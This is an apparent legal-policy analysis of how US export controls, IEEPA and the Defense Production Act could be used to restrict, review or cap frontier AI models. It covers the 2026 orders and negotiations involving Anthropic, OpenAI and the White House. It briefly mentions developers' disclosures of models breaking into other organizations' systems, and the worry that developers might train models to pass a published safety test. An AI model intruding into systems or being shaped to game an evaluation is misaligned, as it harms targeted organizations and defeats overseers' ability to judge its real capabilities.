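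The government will probably argue that Anthropic could not tell an accountant from an intelligence officer, so a narrower order would have been easy to evade. This argument has some merit, since an intelligence service could get access through a user in a friendly country. But most online services have the same problem, and accepting the argument in full would let BIS turn a rule about a few countries into a worldwide license requirement for almost any online service.

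Rozenshtein concluded on June 15, before the letter was public, that the legal authority was "plausible". He was judging whether export control law could support this kind of order, and he already doubted that remote use was an export. The Harvard Law Review's essay, written with the text available, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". These views are closer than they appear. If a court had decided the case, it would probably have accepted a control on the weights, but the government would have had serious difficulty defending a license requirement for every foreign user.

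### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, asking the judge to cancel the directive and block its enforcement. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute and that Fable and its answers were protected "informational materials".

A week later, Commerce withdrew the controls, and Legion dropped the case once its access returned. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the suit had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. But courts generally decide only live disputes, and Legion had already regained the access it sued for, so Commerce kept its interpretation of the law without having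 to defend it to a judge.

The order's speed also raised a procedural question. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(2), which they read as requiring public notice and consultation between agencies before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler told the July hearing there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He said is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications.

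That answer is reasonable for a letter under section 744.22. It is less complete for the emerging-technology provision, because the House members asked about a procedure that Congress attached to that power. A future challenger could raise this gap in court, especially if the restriction lasted long enough for a court to rule on it.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced milder pressure that month. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A person familiar with the talks said officials were concerned because the model had abilities similar to those of Mythos.

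In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on June 26, OpenAI said that it was limiting the model's release to partners at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. It objected to making this "the long-term default" because it would keep the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems, but it accepted the limit as the fastest way to a wider release.

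The decision to open the model to everyone followed further testing by CAISI and meetings between OpenAI and officials. The company kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026).

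On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official was right about the law, since OpenAI would not have violated the June executive order by launching earlier.

But refusing would have been a considerable risk for OpenAI. By Sacks's account, Anthropic had refused a request to fix or withdraw a model shortly before it received a binding order, and OpenAI could reasonably expect that refusing a similar request might lead to a similar order. Kessler made this connection openly in July, when he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

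OpenAI probably had other reasons besides fear of a letter. Axios reported that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic disabled Fable and Mythos. OpenAI also had its own reasons to carefully test a model with stronger cyber abilities, and a good relationship with officials could help it avoid delays later.

### The unpublished framework

The June executive order gave agencies 60 days to design a regular process, meant to replace model-by-model negotiations. An official confirmed that they met the August 1 deadline but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, adds that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

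OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that planned to attend an August 4 White House meeting about the framework. OpenAI and Anthropic had complained of an inconsistent approach to safety reviews. Their recent disclosures of models breaking into other organizations' systems gave officials another reason to want early access.

The best-documented review since then is of OpenAI's Astra, the first model OpenAI had rated at its own "critical" level for cyber abilities. Altman confirmed in early September that the administration had reviewed it before release. He called the process productive and said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework.

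Altman's remark suggests that the process was already routine for the largest developers. But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had previewed the framework to selected companies and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the administration to publish it, arguing that secrecy strengthens the biggest companies while others have to guess at the rules. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

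Publishing a detailed test of whether a model can attack computer systems could help attackers, and developers might train their models to pass it. These concerns justify some secrecy, but they do not apply to basic procedural rules, such as which companies should come forward, how long a review takes, who decides and how a developer can dispute the decision. The government could publish those rules and keep its test questions classified.

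### De facto licensing or voluntary cooperation

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". It accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but says the steps together gave the president control over the standards for new models, early access to them and the timing of their release. Congress had not explicitly granted that control.

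The think tank worries mainly about favoritism. Without public rules, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back one company while letting its competitor proceed. The think tank presents no evidence that either has happened. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

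Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier argued for a voluntary route in *Kicking the Tires* (2026), a month before the June executive order. They found it unlikely that the president could force developers to submit models for testing under current law, but argued that he did not need to. Developers had good reason to let CAISI examine a model two or three weeks before release, because they would not want the public to blame them for a wave of cyberattacks after they had skipped a government test. If CAISI found a serious danger, the federal cybersecurity agency could help hospitals, local governments and others prepare.

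The voluntary framework has advantages over waiting for Congress. It can start at once, and officials can change the tests as models improve. A developer that cooperates voluntarily may also share more than a legal order could compel. The Astra review at least shows that a major developer will take part without a statute.

Ball and Frazier proposed that CAISI rely on publicly disclosed, objective evaluations, whereas the June executive order put the NSA in charge of a classified benchmark. They also expected the prospect of mandatory review to encourage cooperation. After June 12, developers had to consider the more immediate prospect of an order that could remove a product from the market in an evening.

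"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of the largest developers' position, because they have strong reasons to seek the government's agreement before a major release. But the term is misleading about the law, which imposes no general duty to obtain that agreement. In some ways, this is worse for developers than a real licensing system, because a licensing statute would normally tell a company what standard to meet and how to appeal. Even Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

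A developer can also resist the informal system in ways it could not resist a statute. If it could reliably exclude foreign users, an export letter would do little to stop an American release. It could also sue, and a judge might reject the theory that access is an export. The system has worked so far with companies that wanted to settle quickly, but a developer with less foreign business or more willingness to sue might not settle.

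### Conditions in federal contracts

The government can also influence developers as a customer, because an agency that buys access to a model can set conditions in the contract. Trump used this approach in a July 2025 order against what he called "woke AI". The order directs agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and to write those standards into their contracts.

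The president could use contracts in the same way to support the example agreement. Agencies could require their AI suppliers to report large training runs, submit new models to CAISI and wait for the results before releasing them. The government would not need to show that anything had been exported. If a supplier broke these terms, the agency could end the contract or use any other remedy it provided.

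These terms would bind only companies that want to sell to the government. A developer that earns most of its revenue from private customers could give up its federal work to finish a valuable training run. The ceiling clause would also be hard to justify as a contract term, because it would control a supplier's work for all its customers, not just the quality of what the government buys. Several federal appeals courts blocked President Biden's 2021 requirement that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19, finding that he had probably exceeded his power over procurement. A company could make a similar argument against a general limit on training.

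Informal pressure can lead a developer to accept a request that no contract requires. The Center for American Progress suggests that OpenAI had noticed how the Pentagon treated Anthropic during a dispute over a contract for classified work, shortly before OpenAI signed its own. But Chinese negotiators could hardly rely on a company's fear of losing business as they would on a legal duty, because that fear would vary with the company and the administration.

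### Using the same methods for an international limit

If the United States and China agreed to restrict foreign access to a particular model, an is-informed letter could take effect within hours. No other power used during the summer worked as quickly. But the quick shutdown depended on Anthropic choosing to comply in full, and no court has yet approved the legal theory.

The letter's reach would be harder to control. In June, it cut off Americans whom it did not legally cover, along with users in allied countries. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and said it showed why the European Union needed its own AI. If foreign customers responded by moving to models outside American control, later American orders would cover less of the world's AI use.

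A future letter of this kind might remove much less from the market if the developer had learned from the June order and could sort its users by nationality. Like other export controls, it would also do little to enforce the ceiling clause.

Lutnick was able to reverse the order easily. An American president might be more willing to accept a restriction under an agreement with China because he could suspend it just as easily if China broke its side. But China could not count on the restriction lasting. Commerce lifted the June controls after private talks with one company, and it could lift a restriction under the agreement without asking Beijing, unless the text required notice or consultation.

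China would have difficulty knowing whether the United States was keeping its promise, because is-informed letters go privately to companies. The public saw this one because Bloomberg obtained a copy. The two governments could agree to exchange such letters, but the United States is unlikely to share the NSA benchmarks behind them with a rival, because they reflect what it knows about attacking and defending computer systems. A release clause would therefore need separate tests that both governments could see.

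A public rule issued after the letter would be easier for China to check. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary Commerce Control List category for items BIS has not yet classified elsewhere, to publish the technical features that make a model subject to control. Chinese officials could then compare the rule with the transfer clause. But a rule that covered remote access would still face the legal objections that Legion's lawsuit left unresolved.

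## Using emergency economic powers under IEEPA

Under IEEPA, a president could restrict a foreign customer's subscription to an AI model without settling whether remote use counts as an export, which was a question in the Anthropic dispute. The statute covers dealings with foreigners more generally, including sales of services. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, place it at the center of the modern US sanctions system. By January 2024, presidents had declared 69 national emergencies under IEEPA, and 39 were still in force.

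The statute's origins explain why it is a weak basis for the ceiling clause. Congress first granted similar powers in the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, to control dealings with wartime enemies. In the 1930s, it extended them to peacetime emergencies and to domestic transactions. After congressional committees found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years, Congress restricted the 1917 act to wartime and passed IEEPA in 1977 for other emergencies. It left the power over purely domestic transactions out of IEEPA. A ceiling on training inside the United States would need a power much like that one.

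### How the statute works

To use the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (U.S. Congress, 1977), the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. The president may use the powers only to deal with that threat and must make a new declaration to act against a different threat.

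The order must then apply to property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest". Treasury's sanctions rules define property to include contracts and services, and courts have read "any interest" broadly. In 2002, a federal appeals court refused to unfreeze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity. The charity was an American corporation and legally owned its money, but the court found that foreigners had an interest in the money because they would benefit from it.

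Finally, the president has to choose an action that the statute allows. The statute lists nine verbs, including "investigate", "regulate", "compel" and "prohibit", and eleven kinds of dealing in property, such as acquiring, using, transferring or importing it. Justice Elena Kagan has counted 99 possible combinations. For example, if a Chinese company tried to rent computing time from an American data center, the president could prohibit the transaction because the company would have an interest in the contract.

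The maximum criminal penalties for violating an IEEPA order are the same as for export violations under ECRA, and the civil penalties are similar. But the government has ten years to bring an IEEPA case, twice as long as under ECRA.

An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which is usually easy. Casey and colleagues report that emergencies under IEEPA often last nearly a decade, and the first, declared over the Iran hostage crisis in 1979, was in its fifth decade when they wrote. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's consent, but a Supreme Court decision made that method unconstitutional. Congress now needs to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

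Annual renewal would be another source of uncertainty for a foreign partner. A president who no longer wanted to honor the example agreement could let the emergency lapse, and the orders that depended on it would generally end too.

### Earlier orders that restricted Americans

Presidents have used IEEPA mainly against foreign governments and people, but an order to freeze a foreigner's account also binds the American bank that holds it. Several recent measures have restricted American technology companies and investors more directly.

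In May 2019, Trump issued Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' involvement in American communications and computing. It lets the Commerce Department block dealings in technology from companies that an adversary owns, controls or can direct. Commerce used this power in June 2024 to stop the Russian firm Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. In January 2025, it issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. The rule can stop a Chinese-controlled manufacturer from selling such cars in the United States even if it builds them there. IEEPA can therefore support limits on a domestic sale, but in this case the seller was under foreign control, which met the statute's requirement of a foreign connection.

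The limits on outbound investment came closer to the example agreement, because they used training compute as a threshold. President Biden declared an emergency in August 2023 over China's development of sensitive technologies. Under the Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025, Americans could not make certain investments in Chinese companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, and they had to notify Treasury of investments involving systems above 10^23. In December 2025, Congress wrote a version of the program into law, which gave it a firmer basis than an emergency declaration that must be renewed every year.

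Treasury could use IEEPA to set a numerical AI threshold and punish Americans who ignored it. But the threshold determined which Chinese companies Americans could fund, and it did not limit how much computing an American company could use itself.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department also proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of foreign customers and report transactions that could let a foreign entity train an advanced model capable of aiding cyberattacks. LawAI explains that the proposal relied on an emergency declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. It would have affected Americans too, because a cloud company cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information. The reporting requirement would not have covered a developer's training on its own chips.

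### The exception for informational materials

IEEPA does not let the president "directly or indirectly" regulate or prohibit trade in information. This exception is called the Berman Amendment, after Howard Berman, the congressman who sponsored it in 1988. Congress broadened it in 1994 to cover information in any format or medium. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks and CD-ROMs. Separate exceptions cover personal communications that transfer nothing of value, most humanitarian donations, and ordinary travel.

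The information exception defeated Trump's attempt to use IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. In August 2020, relying on the emergency he had declared in 2019, he ordered bans on transactions with TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and on transactions involving the messaging app WeChat. The Commerce Department then told American companies to stop providing services the apps needed, such as app store downloads.

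In September 2020, a federal judge in Washington blocked the ban on new TikTok downloads. The government argued that it was restricting business deals between companies, not the videos that users shared. The judge replied that IEEPA's exception for informational materials also covers indirect restrictions, and that the purpose of the ban was to stop Americans from using an app to exchange information with people abroad. He blocked the remaining restrictions in December. A judge in Philadelphia reached a similar conclusion in a case brought by three TikTok creators.

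A judge in San Francisco blocked the WeChat ban on different grounds. She found that it raised serious free-speech questions under the First Amendment because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. All these rulings were preliminary, and no appeals court decided the issue before Biden revoked both orders in June 2021. In 2024, Congress passed a separate statute that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

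LawAI regards it as unsettled whether IEEPA's exception for informational materials covers AI models. A developer could argue that model weights are information and that their digital format does not matter. The government could answer that the statute's examples are things people read, watch or listen to, whereas weights are numbers that make a computer perform a task.

The answers a model produces look more like publications than its weights do. However, Treasury's sanctions rules limit IEEPA's exception for informational materials to those that already exist at the time of the transaction. A model writes its answer only after the customer asks, so the government could argue that a subscription is a contract for a service. This argument is stronger for a system that writes software or plans a cyberattack than for one that sells access to a fixed library of text. The TikTok rulings would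 still help a developer, because a ban on the service would indirectly stop its users from receiving information.

The exception does not protect exports that the government controls on national security grounds under the Export Administration Act of 1979, or some that it controls to stop the spread of weapons. If BIS had already put a model's weights on its control list, the government could argue that the exception does not apply. But Congress repealed most of the 1979 act when it passed ECRA in 2018, so the developer could dispute whether a control under the newer statute counts.

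### The Supreme Court's tariff ruling

Any new use of IEEPA must now be consistent with the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). In early 2025, Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He imposed tariffs of 25% on most imports from Canada and Mexico, and at least 10% on goods from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. Small businesses and twelve states sued. On February 20, 2026, the Court held by 6 votes to 3 that the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property did not allow him to impose tariffs.

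Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that "regulate" does not ordinarily mean "tax". The government could not identify another statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. The other eight verbs in IEEPA let the president restrict or control foreign transactions, but not raise money. Roberts also noted that the same words apply to exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax.

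The six justices disagreed about whether they needed to rely on the major questions doctrine. Under this rule, courts want clear words from Congress before they read a statute as granting a power of vast economic or political importance.

| Justices | Did IEEPA authorize the tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applied, although IEEPA is an emergency statute and tariffs affect foreign affairs |
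| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | They did not need it, because an ordinary reading of the text gave the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It should not apply in foreign affairs, and the text was clear enough in any case |

Roberts considered it significant that no president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the law's half century. He also cited the government's own estimates that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and had supported international deals worth $15 trillion. In his view, Congress would not have handed over so much power in vague words.

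Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion but understood the doctrine differently. Gorsuch sees it as protecting Congress's lawmaking power by requiring a clear statement before the president can claim a major part of that power. Barrett sees it as a way of reading a statute in context, so less explicit evidence could satisfy her. Like Kagan, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson relied on the text, but she also relied on committee reports, which described a power to freeze and control foreign property.

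Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports. A court had upheld President Richard Nixon's 1971 tariffs under wording in the 1917 act that Congress reused in IEEPA two years after the ruling. Kavanaugh thought it made little sense that a president could block all imports from China but not charge a $1 tariff on them. Justice Clarence Thomas joined this dissent and added that the Constitution gives Congress wide freedom to delegate its powers over foreign trade.

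The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) points out that Roberts's section on the major questions doctrine is not binding, because only three justices supported it. The Court therefore did not decide whether the doctrine applies to other foreign affairs statutes. It also did not weaken the usual sanctions powers. The majority cited bans on Sierra Leone's diamonds and on dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process as normal uses of IEEPA, and Kagan wrote that the power to regulate imports would also support quotas.

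An AI limit would avoid the problem that defeated the tariffs, because the ceiling clause would prohibit an activity and raise no revenue, and IEEPA lists "prohibit" among the powers it grants. The government would have more difficulty showing a foreign interest in the property, as the statute requires. The three dissenters would have to apply that requirement too, since Kavanaugh reads foreign affairs statutes as Congress wrote them.

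Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would probably also ask why nobody had found a power over domestic research in IEEPA before. The president could cite Gorsuch's suggestion that the major questions doctrine may have less force when a statute overlaps with the president's own constitutional powers, which include diplomacy. But the president would be using the results of his diplomacy to regulate private business, and in the same discussion Gorsuch quoted a scholar who wrote that the president has no independent power to regulate even foreign commerce directly.

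### Transfer, release and reporting

IEEPA fits the transfer clause best where foreign customers pay for access. The president could declare an emergency over foreign hackers and intelligence services that use American AI, or try to rely on the existing cyber emergency. He could then prohibit developers from selling foreign nationals access to listed models without a license. Each customer would have an interest in a contract, and the sale would be the kind of transaction IEEPA covers. If a developer claimed the information exception, the government would argue that the developer was selling a service.

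Restrictions on transferring model weights would be legally safer under export control law (ECRA) than under IEEPA. A developer that posted weights online for free would have a stronger claim to be distributing information than one that sold remote access, and the government might not be able to identify any contract with a foreigner. Officials could therefore split enforcement of the transfer clause, using ECRA for copies of the weights and IEEPA for paid remote access. But unless developers could reliably check customers' nationality, an order about foreign customers might also cut off Americans, as happened in June 2026.

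For the release clause, LawAI suggests that the government could require American developers to complete a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. It could also require foreign companies to meet safety conditions before offering their models in the United States. The second requirement would be useful in an agreement with China, because American export controls do not normally cover a Chinese company's sale of its own model to an American. The US government could block a Chinese model that had skipped the agreed tests, even if the Chinese government had failed to enforce them.

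An American developer could avoid the testing requirement by releasing its model only to Americans, since neither the seller nor the customers would then be foreign. It could avoid a condition on an export license the same way.

IEEPA would partly support the reporting clause. When the president uses IEEPA, he can require any person to keep records of the transactions it covers and to report on them under oath, before or after they take place. The government could ask a cloud company about foreign customers' training runs, or a developer about its foreign investors and chip imports. It could also demand the contracts and accounts behind the reports. A university that trained a model above 10^22 FLOP with its own money and equipment would generally have no such transaction to report.

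### Training at home with a company's own chips

The ceiling clause is much harder to enforce. To act against the American company that trains a model above the ceiling in Texas on its own chips, the president would need to find a foreign interest in the chips, the model or the training run. That interest could come from the company's investors, customers or suppliers.

#### Foreign investors

Many large developers have foreign shareholders. SoftBank of Japan, for example, is a major investor in OpenAI. The president could argue that these shareholders have an interest in everything the company owns, since they profit from its models. *Global Relief* would support this argument because the court looked beyond legal ownership.

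But a shareholder normally owns part of a company, not the company's equipment. The comparison with the charity is also weak because the charity raised money to help people abroad, while a developer uses its chips mainly for its own business. Treasury's sanctions practice supports the same conclusion. When Treasury blocks a foreign person's property, it automatically treats a company as blocked only if blocked persons own at least half of it. If one foreign shareholder were enough, the president could use IEEPA to regulate the domestic operations of nearly every large public company in the United States. Even a judge who did not apply the major questions doctrine would hesitate to accept that result.

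The president could more plausibly regulate foreign investment in developers, because it involves foreign buyers' money. He could prohibit foreigners from buying shares in any developer that exceeded the ceiling. The developer could then choose between raising foreign capital and doing a training run above the ceiling.

#### Foreign customers

A foreign customer's subscription gives it an interest in the service it buys, but not in the computing that produced the model. The customer may have subscribed only after the developer trained the model. The president would have a better case for banning foreign sales of any model trained above the ceiling. That would make many large training runs less profitable, but a developer that expected enough American revenue could still go ahead.

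#### Foreign chips

Unlike export control law, IEEPA covers imports. The president might be able to require an import license for chips from Taiwan if a foreign company still had an interest in them when they arrived. He could grant the license only to buyers that promised to respect the ceiling.

The Supreme Court left the power to restrict imports in place, but Kagan's examples of such restrictions concerned the quantity or quality of foreign goods. A license that controlled what an American could do with a chip for years after buying it would be a much broader use of that power. A developer could also buy chips from an American company that had already imported them and paid for them in full.

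The condition would also not affect chips already in the country. A company with 1,000 H100s running at half speed could reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in just over three weeks without importing anything.

A president could combine the three measures, so that a developer that exceeded the ceiling would lose new foreign investment, foreign customers and new chips from abroad. Few of the largest developers could easily accept all these losses, so the package might work as a ceiling in practice. But the more openly the government designed it for that purpose, the more easily a developer could argue that the president was using foreign transactions as an excuse to regulate domestic research. After *Learning Resources*, the developer would probably win against the full package, though a narrower ban on foreign sales of a particular dangerous model might survive.

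#### A rival's AI program as the foreign threat

The order would also have to identify a foreign threat. The president could say that China's AI program threatens national security, and courts have rarely questioned a president's judgment about whether an emergency exists. The declaration would be awkward if China had just become his partner, but he could define the threat more broadly as uncontrolled AI development around the world.

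The government would find it harder to show that a limit on American companies deals with that threat. If the danger comes from a training run in Shanghai, stopping one in Texas does not directly reduce it. The government would have to argue that China will respect the limit only if the United States does. *Dames & Moore* gives this argument some support, because the Supreme Court accepted Carter's use of frozen Iranian assets as a bargaining chip.

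In May 2025, the Court of International Trade, a trial court, rejected a similar argument about tariffs. It ruled that the tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China did not "deal with" drug trafficking because they only put pressure on other governments to act. The Supreme Court struck the tariffs down on another ground and did not settle the point. The government would have a somewhat better case with the ceiling, because the agreement would commit China to a specific limit in return. But the ceiling would restrict an American company's own property, whereas Carter used Iranian property as leverage over Iran.

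The president might instead say that the training run in Texas is dangerous in itself. Even if that were true, the threat would come mainly from inside the United States. He could add that foreign spies might steal the finished model, which would make part of the threat foreign. But he would still have to find a foreign interest in the company's chips or its training run, and spies have no property interest in a model they might steal later.

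The agreement would give China a diplomatic interest in American compliance, but not the interest in property that IEEPA requires. A developer that trained in the United States on its own chips would therefore very likely defeat a general ceiling imposed under IEEPA.

### Two other emergency statutes

If the United Nations Security Council adopted the limit, the president could try using section 5 of the UN Participation Act of 1945, which lets him carry out certain measures the Council requires, without first declaring a national emergency under IEEPA. According to Casey and colleagues, President George H. W. Bush cited it with IEEPA in 1992, when he ordered the transfer of frozen Iraqi assets under a Council resolution.

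Section 5 would help most with the transfer clause because it lets the president restrict economic relations and communications between foreigners and people under US jurisdiction. The Berman Amendment limits only IEEPA powers, so a developer could not clearly use it against an order under section 5. The developer could still raise a free speech claim.

The ceiling would again be hard to impose. Section 5 also mentions economic relations "involving any property subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and the president could argue that these words cover an American company's chips. In context, they seem to concern economic relations with foreign countries, since Congress wrote the section to carry out international sanctions. A judge looking for clear authority for a domestic ceiling would probably not find it there. The Council would also have to adopt the limit first, and any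 of its five permanent members could veto it.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 does not require a foreign interest. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the president can close radio stations and some devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, or authorize the government to control them. The devices must emit frequencies between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and be suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. LawAI thinks the definition could arguably include most of the computers used for AI, but calls using the section this way "completely unprecedented" and unlikely.

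The navigation requirement is the main obstacle. Congress added these devices to the law in 1951, when it feared that enemy aircraft or missiles could use radio signals to find American targets. A data center's chips give off some radiation, but that does not make them useful to a pilot miles away. The government could argue that an AI system running on the chips can help with navigation, but this would extend the provision from signals that guide aircraft to computers that calculate routes. The president could then close almost any modern computer in an emergency. A court that refused to read "regulate" as authorizing tariffs would be unlikely to read a provision about radio signals that broadly.

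## Using the Defense Production Act

The DPA gives the president more power over purely domestic business than export controls or IEEPA. It requires neither an export nor a foreign interest in property, so it could in principle apply to a company that trains a model in Texas on its own chips. Congress passed it in September 1950 to organize industry for the Korean War and let four of its seven titles lapse after the war, according to Levin's House subcommittee testimony, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (2025). Those titles included powers to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control credit, so a president could no longer use the Act to take over a data center.

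### What the three remaining titles allow

Title I covers priorities and allocations. Under the priorities power, the president can make a company accept an order that promotes the national defense and fill it before its other customers' orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main system, in which orders rated "DX" come before those rated "DO", and both come before unrated orders. *Defense Production Act Lapse* (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, 2025) reports that agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders from fiscal 2018 to 2024. In April 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services used the power for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators.

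The allocations power goes further. It lets the president decide who gets "materials, services, and facilities", in what amounts and on what conditions.

Title III lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production. The president must usually first determine that the item is essential to the national defense and that industry will not supply it in time without help. In July 2025, the mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would use this title to buy $400 million of its preferred stock.

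Title VII contains two powers that matter for AI. Section 705 lets the president demand information from "any person" when he considers it necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Section 708 lets companies make government-approved agreements that might otherwise violate antitrust law.

### The meaning of "national defense" and the penalties

The Act's definition of national defense extends well beyond the armed forces. It includes energy production, space, stockpiling, some aid to foreign countries, the protection and repair of critical infrastructure, and homeland security, which Congress added in 2009. A president could therefore argue that an AI limit serves national defense, as the Act defines it, by preventing cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals.

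The Act's penalties are much weaker than those for export violations. The maximum fine for refusing to provide information is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I sets the same maximum fine for willfully disobeying an order and allows up to a year in prison. Federal sentencing law may allow a larger fine against a company, but prosecutors would first have to win a criminal conviction.

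A $10,000 fine would matter little to a large developer. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its top speed, a frontier training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $110 million in computing alone, or 11,000 times the fine. A run at the example agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.1 million. The fine would be significant only near the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, where a run would cost about $11,000.

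The government's better remedy is section 706, which lets it ask a judge to order compliance. A developer that continued a training run after such an order could be held in contempt of court. But the judge would first have to agree that the Act authorized the government's demand.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

The government has used the DPA to oversee AI developers once. In Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. Companies had to report their training runs, how they secured those runs, who held the model weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models behave dangerously.

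Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 100,000 H100s.

The order cited the DPA without naming a section. LawAI concluded from the order's wording and later official statements that the order relied mainly on section 705. Commerce announced on social media that it had begun requiring reports by late January 2024, before it proposed a public rule. BIS proposed one that September, which would have required companies to report every quarter on large training runs they were conducting or planned to begin within six months, and to answer BIS's follow-up questions within 30 days.

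BIS never finalized the rule. Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months. No court had ruled on whether section 705 supported the order.

### Can the government demand reports, tests or both?

LawAI reads section 705 in the government's favor. The section allows officials to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and LawAI found the main public objections to Biden's order legally dubious. One was that AI did not present a national emergency, which section 705 does not require.

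LawAI still considered the order unusual. BIS normally uses section 705 to survey an industry at one point in time, while Biden wanted reports on an "ongoing basis". BIS had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. When Congress renewed the DPA in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that using section 705 to collect such data in peacetime would intrude on American businesses.

Ball and Frazier are more skeptical. They describe Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the rest of the Act. In their view, its power to collect information is mainly for finding weak points in supply chains before a war or similar emergency. They doubt that the president could use it to make developers submit models for vetting, because most models have little direct connection to a specific defense program.

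The two analyses differ partly because they cover different demands. LawAI considered whether officials could collect the test results that Biden's order made companies report, while Ball and Frazier asked whether officials could make a company hand over the model itself. A written report on a training run is much more like an ordinary BIS survey than government testing is.

Section 705 also lets officials inspect a company's property, so the government could argue that testing a model counts as inspection. A judge might accept that argument for a model with clear military uses. Even then, the power to inspect a model does not let officials delay its release.

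LawAI has the better argument on reports, since the Act's text is broad and BIS could explain why it needs to know what the AI industry can do, but Ball and Frazier are more persuasive on compulsory review before release.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA to obtain Anthropic's AI model, Claude, with fewer restrictions. Its contract with the company barred the military from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to accept this term. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, reports that Hegseth warned the government could otherwise compel the company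 to provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms.

Anthropic confirmed the threat two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had threatened both to label the company a supply chain risk and to use the DPA to force it to remove its safeguards. He called these threats "inherently contradictory" because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it.

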